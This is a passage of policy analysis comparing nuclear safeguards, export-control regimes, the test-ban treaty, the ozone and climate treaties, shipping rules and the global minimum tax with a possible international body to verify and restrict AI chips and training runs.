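How much the IAEA can inspect depends on which agreement a state has accepted. The model texts are in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

The oldest type of safeguards agreement, from the 1960s, is item-specific. It covers material and facilities that another state or the agency supplied on condition of safeguards, anything the host volunteers, and products such as plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor. But the host can still run an uninspected reactor next to a safeguarded one. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements of this type.

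The NPT requires all its non-nuclear-weapon members to have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The state declares what it has, and the agency checks the declaration. The state may withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine. It must tell the agency but need not reveal anything classified.

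The Additional Protocol, a supplement the IAEA introduced in 1997, helps inspectors look for activities that a state has not declared. The state must also report its uranium mines, its manufacture of sensitive equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other relevant locations with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another part of a site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples at places the agency chooses, because nuclear work tends to leave traces in dust, soil and water.

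The table uses the June 2025 counts from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The second row was calculated by subtraction.

| Agreement | States | What a compute version would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | 3 | Chips supplied by members, and any sites the state volunteered |
| Comprehensive only | 45 | All AI chips that the state declared |
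| Comprehensive with Additional Protocol | 138 | Declared chips, chip factories, and suspected hidden sites |
| Voluntary, in the five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Data centres that the state chose to offer |

The IAEA can conclude little about some states even when they have an agreement with it. A Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) table of the IAEA's findings for 2024 shows that the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of 190 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, it could conclude this only about declared material. It drew no conclusion for 15 more because they still had an early version of the small quantities protocol, which excuses states with little nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. The IAEA board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness, but 13 states were still using it twenty years later.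 A compute body would probably also excuse states with few chips, and it would need a way to end the exemption quickly, since a country can import a large cluster within months.

Comprehensive safeguards would suit a chip register in some ways. Inspectors can count chips, whereas they must weigh and sample uranium. The IAEA carried out over 3,000 inspections and other field activities at more than 1,300 facilities in 2024, according to its statement to the UN (IAEA, 2025). The chips sold by the end of 2025 could form about 700 clusters at California's threshold, which seems manageable by comparison, but they could form 70,000 at MIRI's, which would be more than 50 times as many sites as the IAEA handles.

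But counting is not enough for chips. To make a bomb, a state has to move or process its uranium, and inspectors can detect that some is missing. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a prohibited model without moving any chips, so inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips computed. They would also have less time. The IAEA classes any route to a bomb that takes two years or less as "near term", and its practice is to check uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month. With monthly visits, inspectors might see a 36-day training run only once.

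### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq was an NPT member with a comprehensive agreement. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the material where Iraq said it was. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, mainly with electromagnetic separators at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings near the ones inspectors had been visiting.

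The inspectors had verified that Iraq's declaration was correct, but they had little means of checking that it was complete. The agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had never used that power at an undeclared site and had no information on which to base a request. Intelligence agencies had also failed to recognise Tarmiya as an enrichment plant, even though electromagnetic separation uses a great deal of electricity.

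The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which took six years to draft and remains voluntary. In 2025, 45 states with comprehensive agreements still had not brought it into force. Iran does not apply it, which leaves the agency with "outstanding concerns regarding undeclared nuclear material", as the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, told the board. A compute body would benefit from having the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, because states that have joined on easier terms have little reason to accept it later.

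Iraq's example also gives reason to doubt that power use will reveal hidden data centres. Satellites may show that a building uses 20 megawatts but not whether it contains AI chips, and chips leave no trace comparable to uranium dust that inspectors could collect outside.

### Taiwan's safeguards

Taiwan's government ratified the NPT in January 1970, when it still held China's seat at the UN. In 1971 the UN gave the seat to Beijing, and the IAEA expelled Taiwan. Most governments then stopped treating Taiwan as a state, but it had a research reactor and was about to build nuclear power plants, so nobody wanted inspections to lapse. They continued under the agreement between Taiwan, the US and the IAEA. The IAEA's 2025 report covers Taiwan in two footnotes. One adds "And Taiwan, China" to the count of states with agreements, and the other says that the names used imply no opinion on any territory's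 legal status.

The arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years, but inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from trying to develop a bomb. The US made it stop plutonium work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the US. Taiwan gave in because it depended on the US for reactor fuel and military protection.

A compute agreement could probably copy the footnotes almost word for word. The balance of power would be different, because Taiwan would be the supplier. The US could still use Taiwan's need for protection as leverage, but it could not threaten the chip industry without endangering its own supply. Taiwan would also have more reason to restrict what inspectors saw, because its factories contain valuable trade secrets, including the designs of TSMC's customers.

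### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India was not an NPT member, so the explosion did not violate the treaty, but it showed that civilian exports could help a state outside the treaty build a bomb. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year and published common export guidelines in 1978. The group included France, a major exporter that did not join the NPT until 1992. Suppliers could therefore coordinate before all of them had joined the treaty.

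The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members. It decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding, so each government applies them through its own export laws. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, members agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other major nuclear items only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material. This excluded India, Israel and Pakistan from most nuclear trade unless they gave up their weapons programmes.

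In 2008 the group exempted India after a US campaign. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests. It placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and could then buy uranium and reactors abroad. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that India had gained a main benefit of NPT membership without giving up its nuclear weapons. China later built more reactors for Pakistan, saying that an earlier contract allowed them, and it has opposed India's entry into the group since 2016.

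A compute body could offer a non-member a similar deal, supplying chips for data centres that admitted inspectors and leaving the country's other chips uninspected. This would raise coverage without adding a member. But money and chips are as interchangeable as uranium. If foreign chips served a country's chatbot users, its domestic chips would be free for a secret training run. The commercial pressure for exemptions would also be stronger than in the nuclear trade, because non-members would want to buy chips every year and in much larger quantities.

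A state that is denied supplies can also build its own industry, as India did. India's next nuclear tests came in 1998, 24 years after its first, though politics as well as supply restrictions caused the delay. A delay that long would span many generations of chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei, a ban on chip supplies to China might delay the country by only a few years.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

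Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed that dangerous exports could come from outside the known group of advanced states that the suppliers had in mind when they wrote their guidelines. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium centrifuges from his workplace in the Netherlands and used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme. He then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. By around 2000 his network had a trading base in Dubai, engineers and suppliers in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, and a factory in Malaysia that made parts for Libya. In October 2003 US, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying parts from the Malaysian factory, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

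Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were parties to the NPT, but neither belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and their export laws were too weak to stop the trade. The factory's managers said they did not know what the parts were for. An arrangement based on a few supplier states could not control exports from either country.

In April 2004 the Security Council used its UN Charter power to bind every member state when it adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires all states to prohibit private actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and to control the export, transit and financing of related materials. India, Israel and Pakistan thus took on duties they had never accepted by treaty. The resolution does not restrict governments' own weapons, and the committee that monitors it can ask questions and arrange help but cannot punish anyone. Many states with little money or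 interest have been slow to write the required laws and even slower to enforce them.

Chip smuggling uses some of the same routes. Alleged cases have involved firms in Singapore and shipments through Malaysia, neither of which makes the most advanced AI chips. A Security Council resolution requiring every state to keep a chip register and punish diversion would fill much of this gap without states having to join a new arrangement. But any of the five permanent members could veto it. They agreed to the 2004 resolution because none of them wanted terrorists to have a nuclear bomb, whereas China would be very unlikely to vote to stop chip smuggling into China. It might support a narrower duty to keep large clusters away from criminals and terrorists.

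Leaked digital files would be a bigger worry with AI than with nuclear weapons. Investigators found electronic drawings of nuclear weapons on network members' computers and could not be sure who else had copies. The buyer of a drawing still needs fissile material and precision parts. But stolen model weights are a finished product that can run on far fewer chips than it took to train them, so export controls on hardware would offer much less protection after a theft.

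### The Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee in which any member could block another's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology, replaced the committee in 1996 and has much looser rules. Its 42 members agree on lists of goods to control, including some chips and chip-making equipment, and tell each other about certain sales, but each government decides for itself whether to allow an export.

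The Wassenaar Arrangement's members include the US, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, four of the five states that Belfield considers essential for controlling AI chips. Taiwan, the fifth, is not a member but bases its control list largely on Wassenaar's. China, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members either. Russia is a member, and because the lists change only by consensus, it can block new controls on technology that its armed forces want.

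Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have acted outside it to control exports. The US, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in early 2023 on restricting chip-making equipment for China. In 2024 several members, including the US, the UK, Canada, France and Japan, put similar controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology into their national laws. The US waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that had done so. In 2025 the European Union added to its common list items that the Wassenaar members had failed to adopt.

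These small groups are probably the better model for compute. Consensus among 42 states was slow even when relations were good, and US chip controls have needed repeated revision as manufacturers released new products. But matching national laws provide no shared inspectorate, and one government can change its rules without asking the others. The broader list also gave exporters in 42 countries roughly the same rules, so they had less reason to complain about losing customers to foreign competitors.

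### The test-ban treaty's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. It lists 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, and it will enter into force only when all of them have ratified it. This requirement was meant to prevent the treaty from binding some nuclear-capable states while others went on testing, but it lets any one of the 44 block the treaty from taking effect. India objected to being listed and has never signed.

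The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. About 180 states have ratified it, but it requires ratification by 44 listed states, and nine of those are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US, China, Israel, Iran and Egypt have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The NPT needed ratification by only the US, the UK, the Soviet Union and forty other states, and it took effect within two years of opening for signature. France and China joined in 1992. If the treaty had required their membership, it would have started 22 years later. This is a strong argument against making a compute treaty wait for a long list of states to join. The MIRI draft requires only the US and China, which still gives two states a veto, but a pause without either of them would accomplish little.

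The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring system is already operating. More than 300 stations and laboratories monitor vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, although North Korea had never signed the treaty. The system can detect tests by states outside the treaty because the signals from an explosion cross borders.

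The remaining gap is in resolving doubtful cases. In February 2026 the US accused China of having conducted a nuclear test, and China responded publicly, according to documents listed by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Norwegian seismologists published an assessment of an event near China's old test site in June 2020. Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but the treaty permits on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

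Before it had many members, a compute body could collect satellite images, customs data and electricity records to locate the large data centres roughly. It could not detect a training run from abroad the way a seismometer detects a nuclear test, because heat and power use look much the same whether chips are training a model or serving customers.

### Few nuclear states, or persistent holdouts

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Israel probably had its first before the NPT took effect, so India, Pakistan and North Korea are the only lasting additions in the 56 years since. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined in 1993 and 1994 and gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Argentina and Brazil ended their rival nuclear programmes and also joined.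 On this reading, the NPT worked well despite its incomplete membership, because most governments no longer had to fear that their neighbours would build a bomb.

On a less favourable reading, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to restrain the states that mattered most. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and decades of pressure did not make any of them disarm. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after leaving. The low number of nuclear states may also owe more to American security guarantees and the expense of a weapons programme than to the treaty. States that did not want weapons were the most willing to sign, so the members' good record does not prove that membership restrained them.

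The reading that matters for compute depends on the kind of harm AI could cause. If damage grows with the number of developers that ignore safety rules, an arrangement that kept that number to nine would be a considerable success. If one uncontrolled model could be fatal, the nuclear record is a bad precedent, since four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Deterrence has helped the world live with those arsenals, but it would not restrain a system that its own developer could not control.

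The favourable reading also depends on fissile material staying hard to get. A bomb needs about as much fissile material as it did in 1970, and producing it still takes specialised plants and usually years of work. Compute has no such lasting barrier, because the amount needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

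## How ozone, climate, shipping and tax arrangements treat outsiders

Refrigerants, steel, ships and company profits cross borders every day, unlike plutonium, which is rare and closely guarded. Governments that regulate them have had to deal with business moving to states outside their rules, and rules on AI training are likely to cause the same problem.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFC production and consumption, and later amendments required a phase-out. The most worrying outsiders were China and India, which had over a third of the world's people and were about to buy refrigerators in huge numbers. CFCs were also easy to make, so factories could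 have opened in any non-member state to supply members that were closing theirs.

The protocol cut non-members off from trade. The current text of *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, has banned imports of the original group of CFCs and related gases from non-members since 1990, and exports to them since 1993. The 1987 wording, also published by the Secretariat, was weaker because it banned only developing-country members from exporting to non-members. The article has different rules for chemicals, goods and know-how, each of which has a rough equivalent in AI.

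| Category | Ozone example | Compute equivalent | What the parties did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled substance | CFCs | AI chips | Banned imports and exports |
| Product containing it | Refrigerators | Servers | Banned imports of listed products |
| Product made with it but not containing it | Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs | Software written by a model trained outside the rules | Considered a ban but never adopted one |
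| Technology for making it | CFC factories | Chip-making machines | Agreed to discourage exports and stop new subsidies |

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that experts found the third ban impracticable. Such a ban would be no easier to apply to AI, because a customs officer can find chips in a server but cannot tell from a piece of software whether the model that wrote it had a licence.

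Article 4 also lets members trade with a non-member they find in full compliance. A compute treaty could use the same clause to let members supply Taiwan without asking China to accept Taiwan as a party. Another clause treats a state as a non-member for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. Under a similar clause, a state that signed the first version of a compute treaty but ignored every later threshold could not still receive all its chips.

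Members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. In Barrett's general model, countries prefer to let others bear the cost of cooperation. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that trade sanctions change this, because each country then wants to join if enough others do. Suppose joining costs a country 6 and losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. If members account for 40 per cent of that trade, staying out costs the country 4, so it stays out. Once members account for more than 60 per cent, the country joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next one.

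For compute, which states joined would matter more than how many. A country that imports all its advanced chips could lose its whole supply once the few supplier states had joined.

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that they will carry it out. Barrett thinks this ban was credible because of leakage: members that closed their CFC factories did not want to lose the business to factories abroad, so they had their own reason to refuse imports. By the same reasoning, a threat to withhold chips would be more credible from the US than from the Netherlands. The US has AI developers that could lose customers to unregulated competitors, whereas for the Netherlands, carrying out the threat would mainly mean losing sales of machines.

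The other inducement was the Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, through which rich members pay poorer members' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests that the trade threat alone had not been enough to bring in the two countries that mattered most. Barrett gives the payments a smaller role. He argues that they made the threat fair, since a poor country could comply without bearing the expense, but that they also created the new problem of getting rich countries to pay.

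That problem has returned. The protocol now covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. The official estimate of the fund's needs for 2027–2029 was $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to a July 2026 meeting report from the Ozone Secretariat. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that in November the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The previous three-year total was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

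All 198 parties accept the original protocol, and 176 of them have ratified the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs in 2016. The ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not begin until 2033, so most of these countries joined well before it could hurt them. The 22 that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq and Qatar.

Every country eventually joined the original protocol, so there are no holdouts to test Barrett's explanation against. He acknowledges that conditions were unusually favourable. Replacing CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancer it would prevent, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes. An AI developer that gives up a large training run may have nothing equally profitable to sell instead.

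### CFC-11 and cheating by members

Universal membership did not prevent a large violation. Parties had agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and they had reported almost none since 2006. The amount of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, should have fallen steadily in the air as old foam released what it still held. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated from air measurements at remote sites that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

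A change in air circulation could have produced part of this result. The researchers' three-dimensional simulations of the atmosphere showed that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But this could not explain all of it. The difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and most industry is in the north. In autumn, when air from Asia often reaches the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other gases from east Asian factories. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to start releasing its gas much faster, so new, unreported production was the best explanation.

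Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down where the global rise in CFC-11 emissions came from. Emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They found no significant increase elsewhere, but much of the world has no station close enough to detect one, so the source of the rest is unknown.

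The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes earlier reports that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas, and says Chinese authorities had closed some illegal factories. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the rise.

China had been a party for over twenty years when this production began, so a ban on trade with non-members did not help. Public evidence from scientists seems to have been enough to make the government act. A compute body would have a harder time getting such evidence, because a training run leaves nothing outside the building comparable to CFC-11, which stays in the air for around half a century and lets chemists detect a violation years later. The delay would also matter more, because a large cluster can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in weeks, while the first finding on CFC-11 was published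 about five years after the rise began.

Monitoring is still patchy even for gases. The Ozone Secretariat listed better regional monitoring among its 2026 meeting topics, and KT Press reports that emissions of another controlled gas, HFC-23, do not match what countries declare.

Some emissions may also come from uses that the protocol allows. It bans carbon tetrachloride for dispersive uses such as solvents and cleaning but permits it as a raw material for other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates from about 12,000 air samples that the region still released 7,600 tonnes a year, more than a decade after the ban. A similar exemption covers CFCs that factories use up making other products, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to growing unreported production.

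A compute treaty that exempted chips used to serve customers would have the same weakness.

### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008–2012. The US signed but never ratified it. China and India ratified it and became members, but the protocol set no caps for developing countries.

The US refusal gave the remaining countries more bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that joined had produced at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The US accounted for 36.1 per cent and Australia, which also stayed out at first, for 2.1, leaving 61.8 per cent. Without Russia's 17.4 points or Japan's 8.5, the total would have been below 55, so either country could block the treaty. Barrett describes how Japan and Canada obtained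 generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying. Russia already had a cap so far above its actual emissions that it did not need to cut anything. A compute treaty that could begin only when its members had a set share of the world's chips would give the last few large prospective members the same power to weaken it.

The protocol did little to punish members either. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But its next cap required its consent, so it could demand a looser one or leave. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, and in 2011 the government announced that Canada would withdraw.

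Production could also move to countries without caps. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tested this in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015). They estimated the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods that each country sold to each other country, including emissions from making the parts. Then they examined how these emissions changed when the importing country took on a binding cap and the exporter did not. The caps increased the total emissions from making such imports by around 8 per cent, and the emissions per unit of imports by about 3 per cent.

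The 8 per cent figure is a rise in imported carbon, not a leakage rate, which would compare that rise with the cut at home. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), an earlier article by the same economists, comes closer to measuring leakage. It found that the caps reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but had no detectable effect on a country's carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from producing its imports. Taken literally, this means that imports cancelled out the whole cut. Simulations reviewed by the UN's climate panel in 2007 had predicted leakage of only 5 to 20 per cent.

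The truth may well lie in between, because failing to detect a change in the footprint does not prove that there was none. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before many countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have grown even without Kyoto's caps. *Free Trade and Global Warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2003) shows that, in theory, cuts by rich countries can lead poorer trading partners without caps to reduce their own emissions out of self-interest. Still, the trade data give more reason to expect some leakage than none.

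Leakage could be faster with compute. A steel company needs years to build a mill abroad, whereas a developer that finds spare chips in another country can rent them within days. Spare capacity would limit how much training could move at first.

### The EU's charge at the border

The EU makes its own heavy industry pay for carbon emissions, and it now charges importers too. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied since 1 January 2026 to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From February 2027, importers will buy the first certificates, which cover their 2026 imports. The charge will rise until 2034 as the EU phases out the free permits it gives its own producers.

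Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU carbon price is €80 a tonne. Once the free permits are gone, the importer will owe €160. If the steelmaker has paid a carbon price of €30 a tonne at home, the importer can deduct €60 and pay the EU €100. The exporting country therefore has a reason to impose its own carbon price, since otherwise the EU gets the money.

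It is too early to know how much leakage the charge prevents. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had planned to do so for years, so the EU's charge was at most part of the reason. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization.

Barrett foresaw the main practical difficulty in 2008. Two identical steel bars can have very different emissions, depending on how the factory got its electricity. The EU lets companies report verified figures and applies default values, which are usually unfavourable, to those that don't. But a company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the charge without reducing emissions.

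AI developers could do the same. A company could sell members a model trained under their rules and keep a larger, unregulated one for customers at home. The EU AI Act already has this gap. To close it, members would have to make market access depend on how the company trained all its models. Most foreign governments would object, and inspectors would need access to data centres that never served a customer in a member state.

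### Ships and the choice of flag

On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state, the state where it is registered, has authority over it. Owners can choose that state. In the 1920s some American owners moved passenger ships to Panama's register to serve alcohol during Prohibition, and many others followed to save on taxes and wages. By the start of 2024, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had about 46 per cent of the world's shipping capacity on their registers, according to UN Trade and Development. Owners in Greece, China and Japan controlled around 40 per cent of the fleet. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registers.

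A state that earns fees from ships that rarely visit it has little reason to inspect them strictly. Port states partly make up for this. Under MARPOL, the main convention against pollution from ships, members must apply its standards to ships from non-member states so that those ships get "no more favourable treatment". The main safety convention has a similar rule. An inspector in Rotterdam can therefore detain a substandard ship whether or not its flag state has accepted the relevant convention.

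European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under an agreement made in Paris in 1982. Their inspectors detained about 4 per cent of the ships they checked in 2024, slightly more than in 2023. This figure does not measure the share of substandard ships in the world fleet, because inspectors check ships with poor records more often, which raises it, and never see ships that stay away from the region's ports, which probably lowers it. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region.

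Port inspection also left flag states little reason to stay outside the conventions. A non-member's ships would face the same standards in foreign ports, but without a member's certificates to show. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have joined MARPOL, whose members register nearly all of the world's tonnage. Flag states still differ in how strictly they enforce the rules they have accepted.

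This works because most cargo ships visit many ports. If 60 per cent of ports enforce the rules and a ship makes five calls at random, the chance that at least one is at an enforcing port is:

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99 per cent

Shipowners can avoid port enforcement entirely if they can choose ports that don't apply the rules. Since 2022 hundreds of mostly old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers such as India and China while avoiding Western ports, insurers and banks. By December 2025 the EU had barred almost 600 of them from its ports, but a ban has little effect on tankers that don't plan to go there. India and China inspect ships in their own ports but do not recognise EU sanctions. Some of these tankers have also sailed under flags of countries that never registered them. This can make them easier to stop, because the law of the sea allows warships to board a vessel that they reasonably suspect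 of having no nationality.

A data centre is easier to regulate than a tanker in one respect, because it cannot leave its host state. But its owner can choose the host before building, as a shipowner chooses a flag, and a developer can choose again every time it rents chips. Host states could compete for this business with light rules, as ship registers do. Inspectors would also lack the advantage they have with ships, which must keep returning to port, because a data centre need not go anywhere once it has its chips.

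Members could inspect only what crosses their borders, such as exports of new chips and imports of AI services. A commercial developer with customers in many countries would face these inspections, as the ordinary cargo ship does. A military laboratory or a company that sold only at home could avoid inspection of its services, like the tankers, but foreign navies could not board it as they can a tanker.

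### The global minimum tax

Companies can move profits more easily than they can move factories. For example, a group may assign its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, 2023) estimates that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

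In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Countries do not have to adopt the tax, but if one taxes a group at less than 15 per cent, the agreement lets others collect the difference.

Suppose a subsidiary makes €100 million in a country that taxes profit at 5 per cent. It pays €5 million there. The missing 10 percentage points come to another €10 million. (The real rules first exempt a small return on local wages and equipment, which this example ignores.) The right to collect the €10 million passes from one country to the next:

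| Who may collect | When | Groups with a US parent since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The low-tax country, through a domestic top-up tax | First | Still liable |
| The parent company's country | If the low-tax country does not collect | Exempt |
| Other countries where the group operates | If neither of them collects | Exempt |

In the last case, the countries divide the money according to their shares of the group's employees and tangible assets, weighted equally. If country A has 60 per cent of the employees and 80 per cent of the assets, and country B has the rest, A gets 70 per cent, or €7 million, and B gets €3 million.

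A low-tax country therefore cannot get a large group's tax rate below 15 per cent by refusing to join, because another country collects the difference. Ireland, Switzerland and several other low-tax countries have introduced top-up taxes of their own. The OECD, which hosted the negotiations, estimated in January 2024 that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year worldwide.

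That estimate did not account for an exemption for American companies. The Biden administration had supported the 2021 agreement, but Congress never enacted it, and on his first day back in office in January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the US. Republicans objected most to the rule in the last row of the table, which would let a foreign government tax an American group for profit made in a third country. A bill in Congress would have imposed additional taxes on investors from countries that did this. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 group of large economies agreed in principle to an exemption, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes.

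On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD-led negotiations agreed on the terms. For financial years that begin in 2026 or later, groups whose ultimate parent is in a country with a qualifying tax system can choose to be exempt from the second and third steps. The country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a minimum tax on domestic profits and broad taxation of foreign profits, among other conditions. The US was the only country that qualified at the time. US companies still owe any top-up tax that a low-tax country itself imposes.

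In the example, an American group whose subsidiary pays 5 per cent would now owe the €10 million only if the low-tax country chose to collect it. The US also taxes foreign profits, but it combines them across countries, so high taxes in one country can make up for low taxes in another. This gives low-tax countries a new reason not to adopt a top-up tax, since those without one may again attract American profits. The agreement provides for a review by 2029, which could lead to changes if American profits move to these countries on a large scale.

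A compute body could copy the order in which states collect the tax. The right to supervise a training run would go first to the host state, then to the home state of the chips' owner, then to the states where the developer sells its models. This would settle which rules apply when several members have a claim. But a tax office can collect missing money a year later from a subsidiary on another continent, whereas supervision has to happen during the run, and only the host state can let inspectors in.

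An exemption like the American one would also reduce coverage far more. Five US companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a body that applied its rules to chip owners but exempted groups with a US parent would have covered less than 29 per cent of that compute at the end of 2025.

### What outsiders needed

The US could get everything the Kyoto Protocol offered without joining, and the protocol's members had nothing to withhold. The other arrangements all pressure outsiders by controlling access to something.

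| Tool | What outsiders needed | How they could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal trade ban | CFCs, and buyers for goods that contained them | Make CFCs and sell the goods at home |
| EU border charge | European customers | Sell elsewhere, or send only the cleanest goods to Europe |
| Port inspection | Access to ports | Sail only between ports that do not enforce the rules |
| Minimum tax | Subsidiaries and sales in countries that collect it | Obtain an exemption |

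The pressure was strongest on outsiders that would have had to give up most of their business to escape it. A cargo line cannot avoid all the ports that enforce shipping rules, but a tanker with one willing buyer can. For compute, the closest equivalent to those ports is the supply of chips, which everyone needs, but withholding supply puts pressure on an outsider only until its chips are delivered.

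Members that control something outsiders need must also be willing to use that control. The countries collecting the tax controlled access to large markets, but they still gave way when the US threatened to tax their investors. If the US refused to join a compute body, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would control chipmaking machines, factories and memory that American developers need. In principle, that is a stronger position than the tax-collecting countries had. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the US for their defence, and none of the three seems likely to cut off its largest ally to make it accept inspections.
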